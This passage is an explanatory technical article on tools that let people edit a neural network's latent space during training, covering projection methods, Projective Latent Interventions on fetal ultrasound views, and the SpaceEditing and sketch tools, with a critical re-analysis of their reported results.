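# Human correction of a neural network's learned representations during training

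## Learned representations and the ways a person can change them

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which compute their answers through many steps of arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers used in these steps, called weights, on examples with known answers. In the process of classifying a picture, the network computes an internal description of it, and nobody specifies in advance what that description should contain. Researchers call the arrangement of these descriptions across a collection of pictures the network's representation, or latent space. Since 2020, several research groups have built tools, some for pictures and others for text, that let a person inspect a network's representation, change it by hand and then train the network further so that it learns the change.

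### One picture on its way through a network

CIFAR-10, which many of these experiments use, contains 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers. These numbers pass through several hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function. The last hidden layer produces a feature vector, a list of perhaps 512 numbers, which is the only information about the picture that the final layer receives. The numbers in this list are the coordinates of a point in 512-dimensional space.

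As an example, a made-up network classifies photographs as car, truck or ship using a feature vector of two numbers, each called a hidden feature. The first hidden feature responds to street scenes and the second to large wheels. For a photograph of a truck parked in a street, the hidden layers produce the feature vector (1, 2). The final layer then scores each class by a weighted sum of the two features. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials.

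| Class | Weight on "street" | Weight on "wheels" | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.72 |
| Truck | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.27 |
| Ship | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.01 |

The network chooses the class with the highest probability, which here is "car". The recorded class is "truck", and the network misclassifies the photograph because it gives heavy weight to street scenes. Most cars in the imagined training data stand in streets, so the street is a spurious signal, meaning that it predicts the label but is not what the network is supposed to recognize.

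Training requires a measure of how wrong the answer was, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded class. Here it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.33, and it would reach zero only if the network gave "truck" a probability of one. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives the derivative of this loss with respect to each class's score, which is the predicted probability minus the label, where the label is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. For the truck photograph, that gives 0.72 for car, −0.73 for truck and 0.01 for ship. The computer moves every weight a small step against its derivative. With a step size (learning rate) of 0.1, one update of the final layer lowers the car score to 2.64 and raises the truck score to 2.37. The probability of "truck" rises to 0.43, and a second update raises it above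 the probability of "car".

The weights of the hidden layers change too. The loss on this photograph falls if the "street" number shrinks and the "wheels" number grows, so the computer adjusts the earlier weights to change the numbers in those directions, which moves the point. Real training averages such updates over batches of pictures and makes many full passes, called epochs, through the whole collection.

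### Why the points of one class gather

Write $w_j$ for the final layer's weights for class $j$, $p_j$ for the probability of that class and $y$ for the recorded class. The direction in which a feature vector $h$ should move to reduce the loss fastest is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = w_y - \sum_j p_j w_j .$$

The point should move towards the weights of its own class and away from an average of all the classes' weights. All truck photographs share the same $w_y$, so the updates push them towards the same region.

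Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured how far this goes. They trained 480 networks on seven image collections and kept training them long after they classified almost every training image correctly. The feature vectors of each class moved closer to their class mean, the class means became equally distant from one another, and the networks ended up assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean. More recent work has found exceptions. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) points out that cross-entropy can approach zero just because the feature vectors grow, without full collapse. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, concluded from about 3,900 training runs that AdamW, a widely used update rule, does not produce the complete symmetrical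 arrangement. The feature vectors still cluster by class, however. In one comparison, the measure of scatter within classes fell by 97 per cent under AdamW and by 99.5 per cent under its close relative Adam.

The final layer divides the space into regions, one per class, and a picture is misclassified when its point lies in the wrong region. In the toy network, the border between car and truck is where the "street" number is a quarter of the "wheels" number. The parked truck at (1, 2) lies on the car side and would move to the truck side if its "street" number dropped below 0.5.

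If training runs long enough, the network misclassifies hardly any training images, leaving a person little to correct. In most experiments with movable points, people intervene earlier or use images that are hard for the network to classify. Hinterreiter, Streit and Kainz (2020) intervened after five epochs of training on ultrasound images in *Projective Latent Interventions for Understanding and Fine-tuning Classifiers*, and Geissler, Krupp and colleagues (2025) intervened after 25 epochs in *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)*.

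### Drawing the points on a plane

Nobody can look at 512 dimensions, so the tools draw each feature vector as a dot on a plane. A method for doing this is a projection, and three recur in this field:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the two perpendicular directions along which the points vary most and plots each point's position along them.
- t-SNE converts distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then shifts the dots on the plane until their neighbour probabilities match the original ones as closely as possible. It favours local groupings over large distances.
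- Isomap links each point to its nearest neighbours, measures distances along the links, and places the dots so that their separations approximate those path lengths.

Wei, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *SpaceEditing*, compared these three methods and a fourth on pictures of household waste. They chose Isomap because, they said, it leaves the distances between samples unchanged, but a two-dimensional plot of so many dimensions must generally distort some distances.

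The tools then show the classes in different colours and mark the mistakes so that a person can judge the picture. SpaceEditing marks mistakes with a pink box, and HILL uses a black outline.

### Moving points and switching off features

An edit here is any change a person makes to a representation. One kind of edit is moving points. The person drags the dot for the parked truck from the car cluster to the truck cluster, or moves a whole class away from another that the network confuses it with.

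The other kind is switching off hidden features, which researchers call ablation. A person looks at what a feature responds to, judges it irrelevant and removes it from the calculation. In the toy network, setting the "street" feature to zero turns (1, 2) into (0, 2). The scores become 1 for car, 2 for truck and 0 for ship, and the network answers "truck" with a probability of 0.67, although no weight has changed. Some researchers set the feature to its average instead of zero, so that the final layer still receives a typical value. A recognisable pattern often corresponds to a direction across many components of the feature vector $h$. If $v$ is a vector of length one along that direction, replacing $h$ with $h - (h \cdot v)\,v$ removes exactly the part of $h$ that lies along $v$. To find such directions, some researchers train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a feature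 vector as a sum of a few features, many of which people can interpret.

Disabling a feature constrains the network more strictly than moving a point does. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of systems that take corrections from people, distinguishes feedback added to training as an extra loss from feedback imposed as a hard constraint. It lists FIND, a system in which people disable hidden features of text classifiers, as a hard constraint. The final layer cannot use a feature while it is disabled. Moving a point adds a loss, and the trained network may reflect that correction only partly.

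### Why a moved point needs retraining

Dragging a dot changes the drawing and nothing else. The computer obtained the dot's position from the feature vector, and the feature vector from the pixels and the weights. If the weights stay as they are, the same photograph yields (1, 2) again the next time it passes through the network, and the dot jumps back. The tool therefore stores the new position as a target and retrains the network, that is, trains it further from its present weights, on a combined objective:

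$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{edit}}$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The edit loss measures how far the representation is from the person's arrangement, and λ sets its weight. At λ = 0, this is ordinary training. As λ grows, the network follows the person's arrangement more closely, even if it then fits the labels less well. The classification term is needed because all pictures share the same network weights, so an update that moves one truck's point across the border also moves other points.

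The simplest edit loss, used by Hinterreiter and colleagues, is the squared distance between the dot's current position and its target. Reducing this distance requires calculating how a small change in the weights would move the dot, but standard t-SNE gives only final positions, not a formula for computing them from feature vectors. Hinterreiter and colleagues therefore trained a small second network to imitate t-SNE and passed the error back through it into the classifier. Wei and colleagues find the pictures that surround the dot in its new position and pull its feature vector towards theirs in the original space. Geissler and colleagues compare the position, spread and separation of whole classes.

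The published settings reduce to the same form, because multiplying the whole objective by a constant does not change which network weights minimise it. Hinterreiter and colleagues weighted the classification loss at 0.9 and the edit loss at 0.1 in their ultrasound experiment. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning Deep Neural Networks by Interactively Refining the 2D Latent Space*, the forerunner of SpaceEditing, used 0.89 and 0.11. HILL weights the two losses equally and adds a small term that keeps the features at a constant scale. In the formula above, these settings correspond to λ values of about 0.11, 0.12 and 1. Comparing these values does not show how strongly each system enforces the edits, because each measures its edit loss in different units.

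### How to tell whether an edit helped

Accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly. It can be misleading when classes differ in size. For example, if 10 of 100 pictures show trucks and a network labels eight pictures "truck", six of them correctly, it has made two false positives and missed four trucks. Its accuracy at separating trucks from everything else is 94 per cent, but a network that never used the label "truck" would still reach 90 per cent.

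Precision and recall are computed for one class at a time. Precision is the share of "truck" answers that are right, here 6 out of 8, or 0.75. Recall is the share of actual trucks that the network labels "truck", here 6 out of 10, or 0.6. The F1 score is twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.67, and it is low if either of them is low. SpaceEditing reports micro-F1, which pools the counts over all classes before computing the score. When every picture has one label and receives one answer, micro-F1 equals accuracy, because each error is a false alarm for one class and a miss for another.

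It also matters which pictures researchers use to score the network. They normally split a collection into a training set, from which the network learns, a validation set, on which they compare versions and choose settings, and a test set, which they hold back for the final score. HILL displays validation scores between rounds. If a person uses those scores to decide what to edit next, the final score on the validation set will tend to be too high.

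### The motive, and a forerunner

Proponents wanted both understanding and control. In 2020, Hinterreiter and colleagues wrote of replacing the "passive observation" of such pictures with active interventions. Wei and colleagues criticized ordinary training more sharply in 2022, calling it "a black box" and "uncontrollable". They argued that people could judge training only by the loss and other scores, and could improve the result only by adjusting hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, often over many attempts. Whether editing works better than such tuning is a separate question. In 2025, Geissler and colleagues still presented their tool as the alternative to black-box training.

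The complaint goes too far as a description of 2022. People could already correct labels, collect other examples or redesign the network, and tools for intervening during training had existed for years. One was ReVACNN, which researchers at Korea University and IBM built for convolutional networks, whose hidden layers slide small filters across the image. In the first version, presented in the workshop paper *ReVACNN* (Chung, Suh and colleagues, 2016), users could add or remove filters during training. In one demonstration, a network reached a loss below 1.19 within 15 epochs and roughly kept it after the user added a filter. A network that had the extra filter from the start got stuck at a loss of 1.48. In a second workshop paper that year, Chung, Park and colleagues let users freeze layers that had stopped changing, which saved at least four seconds per epoch.

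A later manuscript on *ReVACNN*, anonymised for peer review, comes closest to the editing tools. The user draws a box around misclassified points in a t-SNE plot and retrains the network on those images, with random others to fill the batch. Choo and Liu (2018), in *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning*, also mention that users can choose the data for the next training step. The user selects points but does not move them, so the network trains further on the recorded labels and is given no target position. The manuscript reports one trial, on a CIFAR-10 network with 98 per cent accuracy on its training images and 80 per cent on test images. After 700 more updates, the network classified all the selected images correctly, and two clusters that had nearly touched were clearly separated. Its accuracy on the validation images had not changed.

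## Moving whole classes apart in fetal ultrasound images

In Projective Latent Interventions, a method by Hinterreiter and colleagues, a person moves whole classes of pictures on a two-dimensional plot, and the classifier then trains further to match the new arrangement. Their paper won the best paper award at a 2020 workshop on interpretability in medical image computing. Hinterreiter, Streit and Kainz (2020) had earlier circulated the method as a preprint under the name *Projective Latent Space Decluttering*. They edited only whole classes. Later tools, such as SpaceEditing by Wei and colleagues, let people drag individual pictures.

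The method has three steps: training a small network to imitate t-SNE, moving the dots, and retraining the classifier towards the new positions.

### A network that imitates t-SNE

Retraining on a moved dot requires the derivative of the edit loss with respect to each weight θ of the classifier. Write $z$ for the numbers that the classifier computes for a picture and $y$ for the position of its dot. By the chain rule,

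$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{edit}}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{edit}}}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}.$$

The first factor follows from the distance between the dot and its target, and ordinary training already computes the last. The middle factor is the problem, because t-SNE does not provide it.

t-SNE centres a bell curve on each point to turn distances into neighbour probabilities $p_{ij}$. A setting called perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that count, fixes the width of each curve. t-SNE then computes probabilities $q_{ij}$ for the dots on the plane, using a curve with heavier tails, and moves the dots to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Because t-SNE adjusts the dots' coordinates directly, it has to run again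 to place the dot if retraining changes $z$ slightly.

The remedy is to train a neural network to map $z$ to two coordinates, as in *Learning a Parametric Embedding by Preserving Local Structure* (van der Maaten, 2009). Training reduces the same divergence as before, but adjusts the network's weights instead of the coordinates. The position is then a differentiable function of $z$, so the error can pass back through it into the classifier.

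Hinterreiter and colleagues used a much smaller network than van der Maaten had, with two hidden layers of 300 and 100 units instead of three of 500, 500 and 2,000. They found that it trained more effectively and gave more reliable results. They first trained it to reproduce a PCA plot, which makes the layout more repeatable from run to run. At their perplexity of 50, they computed distances only to about 150 approximate nearest neighbours of each point, which saves a lot of computation on large collections. A fixed projection network also draws the pictures before and after retraining on the same map, whereas two separate runs of t-SNE may put the same class in different corners.

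The imitation is imperfect. Huang, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Navigating the Effect of Parametrization for Dimensionality Reduction*, compared four projection methods with their neural-network versions. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the original methods separated the classes fairly well, while the network versions drew dense clusters with blurred borders. The network versions kept the overall layout but lost some local detail, and using more than three hidden layers helped little. They attribute the blurring to weak repulsion between points that are not neighbours, and the t-SNE-style version was among the worst affected. The overall layout probably matters most to someone who moves whole classes, but that person may also see two classes overlap where t-SNE itself would have drawn a gap, and try to separate them.

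### Shifting, contracting and retraining

The second step uses two operations. A shift adds the same displacement δ to every dot of a class. A contraction moves every dot of the class a fraction κ of the way towards the class centre $\bar{y}$:

$$y' = (1-\kappa)\,y + \kappa\,\bar{y}.$$

Suppose a dot lies at (4, 6) and the centre of its class at (2, 2). With κ = 1/2, the dot moves to (3, 4), and a shift of (−7, +10) then takes it to (−4, 14). The computer stores (−4, 14) as the target.

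"Class" here means the recorded label. A misclassified picture's dot may lie deep inside another class's cluster, but the operation still pulls it towards the centre of its labelled class and moves it with the rest of that class. The person chooses which classes to separate, in which direction and how far, but doesn't have to find or look at the misclassified pictures.

In the third step the classifier trains on

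$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{edit}},$$

where λ is now the edit's share of the whole objective. The edit loss can cover all the pictures or only those of the classes that the person moved.

A picture's dot can be in the right place on the plane while the classifier still gives the wrong class the highest score. In the ultrasound experiment, Hinterreiter and colleagues projected the six class scores of the final layer, not the feature vector of the last hidden layer, so each picture has six numbers and its dot has two. The derivatives of the dot's position with respect to the scores form a matrix with two rows and six columns, which sends at least four independent directions of change to zero. The scores can shift slightly in any of those directions without moving the dot or changing the edit loss. The classification loss therefore has to correct any wrong scores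 that remain.

### Six views from the 20-week scan

At a pregnancy scan around the 20th week, sonographers look for a set of standard views of the fetus. Hinterreiter and colleagues had about 12,000 such images from 2,694 examinations, which expert sonographers had labelled. They selected the views that existing classifiers tend to confuse, and split these into 4,777 training and 1,024 test images. Three of the six classes show the abdomen, the femur and the spine. The other three show the heart:

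- The four-chamber view (4CH) shows both atria and both ventricles.
- The left ventricular outflow tract (LVOT) is where the aorta leaves the heart.
- The right ventricular outflow tract (RVOT) is where the pulmonary artery leaves it. This class also includes the three-vessel view.

The last class combines two views, which Hinterreiter and colleagues merged after clinical radiologists told them the views were identical. The British screening guidance, *20-week screening scan*, also lists them as alternatives. In *SonoNet*, Baumgartner, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2016) had treated them as separate classes that differ by a slight change in the angle of the probe, and their network often mistook one for the other. Merging the views removed that confusion from the task before any editing began.

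The classifier was SonoNet-64, the largest of Baumgartner and colleagues' networks. After five epochs it could not properly distinguish the three heart views. Hinterreiter and colleagues attributed this to uneven class sizes, since there were about twice as many four-chamber images as RVOT images and three times as many as LVOT images. They then trained the projection network on the classifier's scores. In the resulting plot, they contracted the RVOT and LVOT clusters by half and the four-chamber cluster by a quarter. They also shifted the RVOT cluster by (−7, +10), the four-chamber cluster by (−5, −10) and the LVOT cluster by (+2, −2).

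Two copies of the classifier started from the same point and trained for seven more epochs, one with the edit loss at λ = 0.1 and the other on the labels alone. Comparing these copies is fairer than comparing the classifier before and after the edit, because both copies had the same amount of training.

### Results for each class

The average F1 score for the three heart views was 0.75 without the edit and 0.80 with it. For the other three classes, it was 0.96 and 0.95. Hinterreiter and colleagues concluded that they had improved classification of the heart views without harming the rest. The results for individual classes are less uniform. Each cell in the table below gives the result for the network without the edit, then for the network with it. The last column is F1 calculated from their reported precision and recall.

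| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 as printed | F1 recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVOT and three-vessel | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.38 / 0.73 | 0.56 / 0.76 | 0.52 / 0.75 |
| Four-chamber | 0.82 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| LVOT | 0.42 / 0.61 | 0.46 / 0.28 | 0.44 / 0.41 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
| Abdomen | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.93 |
| Femur | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
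| Spine | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.95 |

Rounding explains all but two of the small differences between the last two columns. For RVOT without the edit, the printed precision and recall give an F1 score of 0.52, not 0.56. With a recall of 0.38, even perfect precision would give only 0.55, so the recall or the F1 score must be wrong. For LVOT with the edit, the printed figures give 0.38, not 0.41. The corrected values slightly increase both the gain for RVOT and the loss for LVOT, and leave the averages for the heart views at roughly 0.75 and 0.80.

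Hinterreiter and colleagues had aimed to improve RVOT and LVOT in particular. RVOT recall nearly doubled, but the edited network found only 28 per cent of the LVOT images, against 46 per cent for its counterpart. The lower LVOT recall is not apparent in the average, which weights each class by its number of test images. The printed averages imply that about two-thirds of the heart images in the test set were four-chamber views and only about an eighth were LVOT. With equal weight for each heart view, the recomputed F1 score still rises, from 0.61 to 0.68, but nearly all of that rise comes from RVOT.

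Dividing recall by precision gives the number of images a network assigned to a class for each image that truly belonged to it. For every 100 LVOT images in the test set, the unedited network labeled about 110 images LVOT, and the edited network about 46. For RVOT, the figure rose from 46 to 94. The edited network seems to have answered "RVOT" for many images that the unedited network took for LVOT, which corrected some mistakes and introduced others.

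The changes in recall involve few images. If heart views made up the same share of the test set as of the training set, the test set had about 400 of them, including perhaps 50 of the LVOT. LVOT recall would then have dropped by about nine images, and RVOT recall would have risen by about 30. Hinterreiter and colleagues report one pair of networks, with no repeated runs or error bars. They also tried several values of λ and several ways of applying the edit loss, but they describe no separate validation set. If they chose among these variants by test score, the reported gain is somewhat too high.

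Both networks also had little training. Baumgartner and colleagues trained theirs for about two days, lowered the learning rate whenever progress stopped and filled every batch with equal numbers of each standard view. A smaller version of SonoNet trained this way reached an F1 score of 0.78 on LVOT images. That test had 14 categories and a huge number of background frames, so the scores are not directly comparable, but 0.78 is far above the 0.44 and 0.38 here. More recently, *Automated Classification of First-Trimester Fetal Heart Views Using Ultrasound-Specific Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reported average F1 scores on five categories of scans from earlier in pregnancy: 0.89 for a standard network, ResNet-18, and 0.91 for one that had first learned from unlabelled ultrasound images. The LVOT problem in the 2020 experiment may be due more to brief training on unbalanced classes than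 to anything a person needed to fix on a plot.

It is also unclear whether the person's arrangement produced the gain. A third copy of the classifier, trained with an edit loss that pointed to the original, unedited positions, would have helped to answer this. A later paper by the same first author, *ParaDime* (Hinterreiter, Humer and colleagues, 2022), gives some reason to want that control. *ParaDime* trained a small network on 5,000 MNIST digits to classify them and, at the same time, to draw them on a plane in the manner of UMAP, a relative of t-SNE. No person edited the drawing. Accuracy stayed practically the same when the drawing task made up anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent of the objective, and in some runs the extra task slightly improved the classifier on new images. MNIST is far easier than fetal ultrasound, and a slight improvement would not account for RVOT recall going from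 0.38 to 0.73, but it could account for part of a five-point gain in an average.

### Embedding response and performance response

The embedding response to an edit is how closely the dots follow the person's arrangement after retraining, and the performance response is the change in precision, recall and F1. An edit can move the dots as intended without improving performance, partly because of the freedom in the six class scores.

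In the ultrasound experiment, the embedding responded fairly well to the corrections. The three heart clusters kept their order on the plane, and their outlines became more compact on the test images, whose dots nobody had moved. The table lists both gains and losses in performance.

Severe edits did worse on both counts. The classifier did not preserve large displacements well. Hinterreiter and colleagues think this is because t-SNE relies on local neighbourhoods, so the projection network learns little about how empty regions far from any data relate to the scores. They advise moving a cluster only into nearby free space. They also found that the other classes need room to adjust, and got the best ultrasound results when they applied the edit loss only to the heart views and let the abdomen, femur and spine clusters move freely.

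Some edits that looked obvious on the plot completely contradicted the classification task, so the two losses pulled the weights in opposite directions. In one run the F1 score for LVOT doubled, but such extreme gains for one class often came with significant drops for others. Someone who cares most about one class might accept that trade-off. But users can't foresee these drops from the plot, and Hinterreiter and colleagues recommend watching both losses closely during retraining.

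On easier images, such as MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the classifiers still worked after more extreme rearrangements, and fairly high values of λ still improved classification. This fits the idea of conflicting losses. When a network can already separate the classes easily, many arrangements of the clusters also satisfy the labels, but there may be few when two views differ by a small movement of the probe. The method therefore gives a person more freedom to rearrange the clusters on easier tasks, where correction is less needed.

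### The person's part in the edit

Hinterreiter and colleagues describe the control as intuitive and expect clinicians to benefit from a classifier that is easier to interpret. In his doctoral thesis, *Visual Explanations of High-dimensional and Temporal Processes* (Hinterreiter, 2022), Hinterreiter again wrote that the method gives users more control and a better understanding of the classifier. However, the team ran no user study. They chose the displacements themselves and typed them in as numbers, leaving an interactive prototype for future work, so the experiment does not show whether a sonographer would find the plot intuitive or learn anything from it.

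The edit also used little medical knowledge. The sonographers' labels already determined which dot belonged to which cluster, and anyone could have decided to separate the heart views by reading the plot and the scores. Loss functions can also push labelled classes apart without a person. The radiologists' only recorded contribution was to advise that two of the views were the same, and Hinterreiter and colleagues acted on this by changing the labels.

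## Dragging misclassified images of sketches, bronzes and head poses

Jiafu Wei of Jilin University and co-workers built two tools that let a user drag individual pictures across a screen, whereas Hinterreiter and colleagues moved whole classes by typing in numbers. *Fine-tuning Deep Neural Networks by Interactively Refining the 2D Latent Space*, a short demonstration paper at the 2022 IJCAI conference on artificial intelligence, presented the first tool, which was for hand-drawn sketches. The second, SpaceEditing, came out as a preprint that year and appeared in 2024 at IUI, a conference on user interfaces. Both start from the idea that people can easily tell apart some pictures that a network confuses, and can teach the network the difference by moving the dots that represent them.

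### The sketch experiment

The sketch tool places pictures by PCA. To connect the plot to the classifier, the team added a projection branch, an extra output that they trained to reproduce each picture's two PCA coordinates. A user drags one dot, or selects several with a lasso or a box and drags them together, then presses a button to retrain the network on

$$L = 0.89\,L_{\text{class}} + 0.11 \sum_i \lVert y_i - y_i^{*} \rVert .$$

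Here $y_i$ is the branch's current position for a moved picture and $y_i^{*}$ is where the user dropped it. The second term includes only pictures the user moved.

The branch serves the same purpose as the imitation of t-SNE in the ultrasound experiment, although PCA needs no imitation because each PCA coordinate is a weighted sum of the numbers in the feature vector, and its derivatives are the weights. A trained branch also has its own weights, and if retraining changes them, the dot can move to its new position while the classifier's hidden layers barely change. The team did not report whether they kept the branch fixed.

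The researchers used nine classes of similar-looking drawings, including apples and clocks, from Quick, Draw!, a large collection of doodles. They trained a small network with four convolutional layers and three further layers until its results were stable. Then they moved between 1 and 30 sketches and retrained the network for one to three epochs. In one trial, the moves widened the gap between neighbouring classes, and accuracy on the test images rose from 86.33 to 86.48 per cent. In the other, the network had mistaken an apple for a clock. After retraining, it recognised the apple, and test accuracy was 86.36 per cent.

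### Seven images out of 4,500

The test set contained 4,500 sketches, 500 from each class, and the network classified about 3,885 of them correctly before any moves. The first trial therefore added about seven correct classifications, and the second added one.

Any accuracy score depends partly on which pictures happen to be in the test set. The standard error measures how much:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.863 \times 0.137}{4500}} \approx 0.005,$$

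which is half a percentage point, or about 23 images. If the network's true accuracy on such sketches is 86.33 per cent, then 95 out of 100 test sets of this size would give it a score between about 85.3 and 87.3 per cent without any retraining. The larger of the two gains is less than a third of one standard error.

This comparison is a little unfair to the method, because the network answered the same 4,500 sketches before and after. Many of them are easy for both versions or hard for both, and only those on which the two versions disagree bear on which is better. A paired test uses just those sketches. The usual one for two classifiers is McNemar's test, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes. Let $b$ be the number of sketches that only the old version got right, and $c$ the number that only the retrained version got right.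 If neither version is better, each disagreement is as likely to fall one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c},$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. With few disagreements the formula is unreliable. In *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026), for example, the researchers switch to exact coin-toss probabilities when fewer than 25 answers differ.

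In the first trial, retraining corrected about seven more sketches than it spoiled ($c - b \approx 7$), but the team reported neither $c$ nor $b$. If it corrected eight and spoiled one, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.04. The p-value rises to 0.065 if it corrected nine and spoiled two, and to about 0.56 if it corrected 57 and spoiled 50. So the gain is significant only if retraining spoiled at most one sketch. That is unlikely, because the team retrained at the original learning rate, and even one epoch at that rate probably changes more than nine of the 4,500 answers. The second trial's gain of one image cannot be significant, because the exact p-value is 1 however many answers changed. Testing the first trial's gain would require only the two counts, or both versions' answers to each test sketch.

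Even a significant result would show only that the retrained network was better than the old one. The team did not retrain a copy without edits, so they could not separate the effect of moving images from the effect of training for one to three more epochs. They also did not state whether the dragged sketches came from the training set or the test set. If they came from the test set, the one-image gain could be the dragged apple sketch, and the seven-image gain could easily come from the 30 images that were moved.

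The team also said that the network learns features faster with this method and that small networks can match large ones, but reported no experiment on either benefit. Four users tried the interface after four to six minutes of instruction, and all found it convenient. In the SpaceEditing preprint, Wei and colleagues themselves wrote that the effect of the earlier method was "not significant".

### An edit loss in the full feature space

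Wei and colleagues also criticized the sketch tool for not working directly on the high-dimensional features. Its edit loss fixes two numbers per picture and leaves the rest of the feature vector free. SpaceEditing uses the dot's new position only to find other pictures, then compares feature vectors of 512 numbers each.

When a user moves a picture with feature vector $m$, the system looks at the plot around the new position and picks the $k$ nearest dots that share the picture's label. It then looks around the old position and picks the $k$ nearest dots with other labels. It retrieves the feature vectors of these neighbours, $p_i$ and $n_i$, and combines each group into a single reference point:

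$$P = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\lVert m - p_i\rVert^2}, \qquad N = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{\lVert m - n_i\rVert^2}.$$

A neighbour that looks close on the plot but lies far away in the full space gets a small weight, which offsets some of the distortion that any flat picture brings. The edit loss adds up, over all the moved pictures,

$$\max\left(\lVert m - P\rVert^2 - \lVert m - N\rVert^2 + \delta,\; 0\right),$$

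where δ is a margin. The formula comes from the triplet loss, a common way of training networks to place pictures with the same label close together and pictures with different labels far apart.

Suppose feature vectors have only two numbers, with $m = (2, 0)$, $P = (0, 0)$ and $N = (3, 0)$, and the margin is 1. The squared distance from $m$ to $P$ is 4 and to $N$ is 1, so the loss is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. If retraining moves $m$ to (1, 0), the squared distances become 1 and 4. The sum is then 1 − 4 + 1 = −2, which is negative, so the loss is zero.

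The picture could have stopped sooner, because the loss reaches zero at (4/3, 0), a little past halfway from $N$ to $P$, and the edit has no further effect from there. While $P$ and $N$ stay fixed, the derivative of the loss with respect to $m$ is $2(N - P)$, which is (6, 0) here, wherever the picture lies. A picture at (2, 5) would start with the same loss of 4, move left at the same rate and stop at (4/3, 5), still far from $P$. The user's edit therefore only pushes the picture across a boundary between $N$ and $P$. In SpaceEditing, the exact spot where the user drops a dot matters only through the neighbours that the system finds there, whereas in the sketch tool that spot is the target.

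The formulas for $P$ and $N$ in the preprint by Wei and colleagues are flawed because they don't divide by the sum of the weights, as a weighted average normally does. Take $m = (5, 0)$ with two neighbours at (3, 0) and (1, 0). The weights are 1/4 and 1/16, and the printed formula puts $P$ at (0.81, 0), which is not between the neighbours. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives (2.6, 0). A single neighbour half a unit away, at (4.5, 0), would get a weight of 4 and put $P$ at (18, 0). In a space of 512 dimensions, where squared distances can easily run into the hundreds, both $P$ and $N$ could end up near the origin, and the edit would exert almost no pull. Perhaps the program normalises the weights and the text omits this step. A reimplementation based on the preprint should include the division.

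### What the user sees

SpaceEditing displays each picture as a thumbnail with a coloured dot for the class the network predicts. Users can hide classes, enlarge a picture by pointing at it, and filter the display by the network's confidence. A history panel lets them return to an earlier arrangement.

Pink boxes mark the misclassified pictures, and other aids guide the user's moves. When the user points at a picture, a line and a circle show roughly where the cluster of its true class lies, and coloured shading in the background shows the area of each class. Wei and colleagues added these aids because a user facing hundreds of thumbnails needs to know where to start.

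The system can mark a picture as wrong and point to its proper cluster only because it already has the recorded label. A user could do the whole job by following the boxes and lines, without looking at the pictures, and such moves probably add nothing beyond the labels. Users contribute their own knowledge only when they depart from the guidance, for instance by choosing a particular place within a cluster.

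### Eight people and three collections

Wei and colleagues tested the system on three small image collections, each with four classes. They used a ResNet18 classifier already trained on other images and froze its first few layers to avoid overfitting. Participants watched a video, practised for ten minutes and then edited for a set time. They decided when to stop retraining.

| Pictures | Training, validation and test images (approximate) | Participants | Editing time |
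|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese bronzes by period | 400, 150, 250 | One archaeologist | 45 minutes |
| Household waste | 400, 100, 200 | One deep-learning researcher | 25 minutes |
| Head poses (up, down, left, right) | 400, 100, 200 | Six graduate students new to deep learning | 20 minutes |

The archaeologist, who had seven years of training in the field, expected the network to confuse bronzes of the late Shang dynasty with those of the early Western Zhou, which followed it. The plot confirmed this, showing no clear border between the two. He noticed that pictures far from the centre of their cluster often came from periods of transition. He sorted the pictures at the centre of each cluster into subgroups by features such as shape, then moved the outlying pictures to where he thought they belonged among them.

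After retraining, the clusters had sharp borders and followed the order of the periods from left to right. Wei and colleagues call this order interesting, but it is weak evidence that the network had learned chronology from the person who dragged the images. Four clusters would fall into the right order by chance one time in 24, or one in 12 if the reverse order also counted. Bronzes of adjacent periods also look alike, so a network that has learned only from labels may well place them side by side.

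The deep-learning researcher worked on the household waste images in three rounds. He saw that the classes with low accuracy were also the most scattered on the plot. In the first round he moved a few stray images next to their clusters and retrained for eight epochs, but little changed. He suspected he had moved too few, so in the second round he moved the misclassified images close to correctly classified ones, tightened every class and retrained for 12 epochs. Accuracy rose clearly. In the third round he mainly separated one class that still had no clear border, and accuracy rose again.

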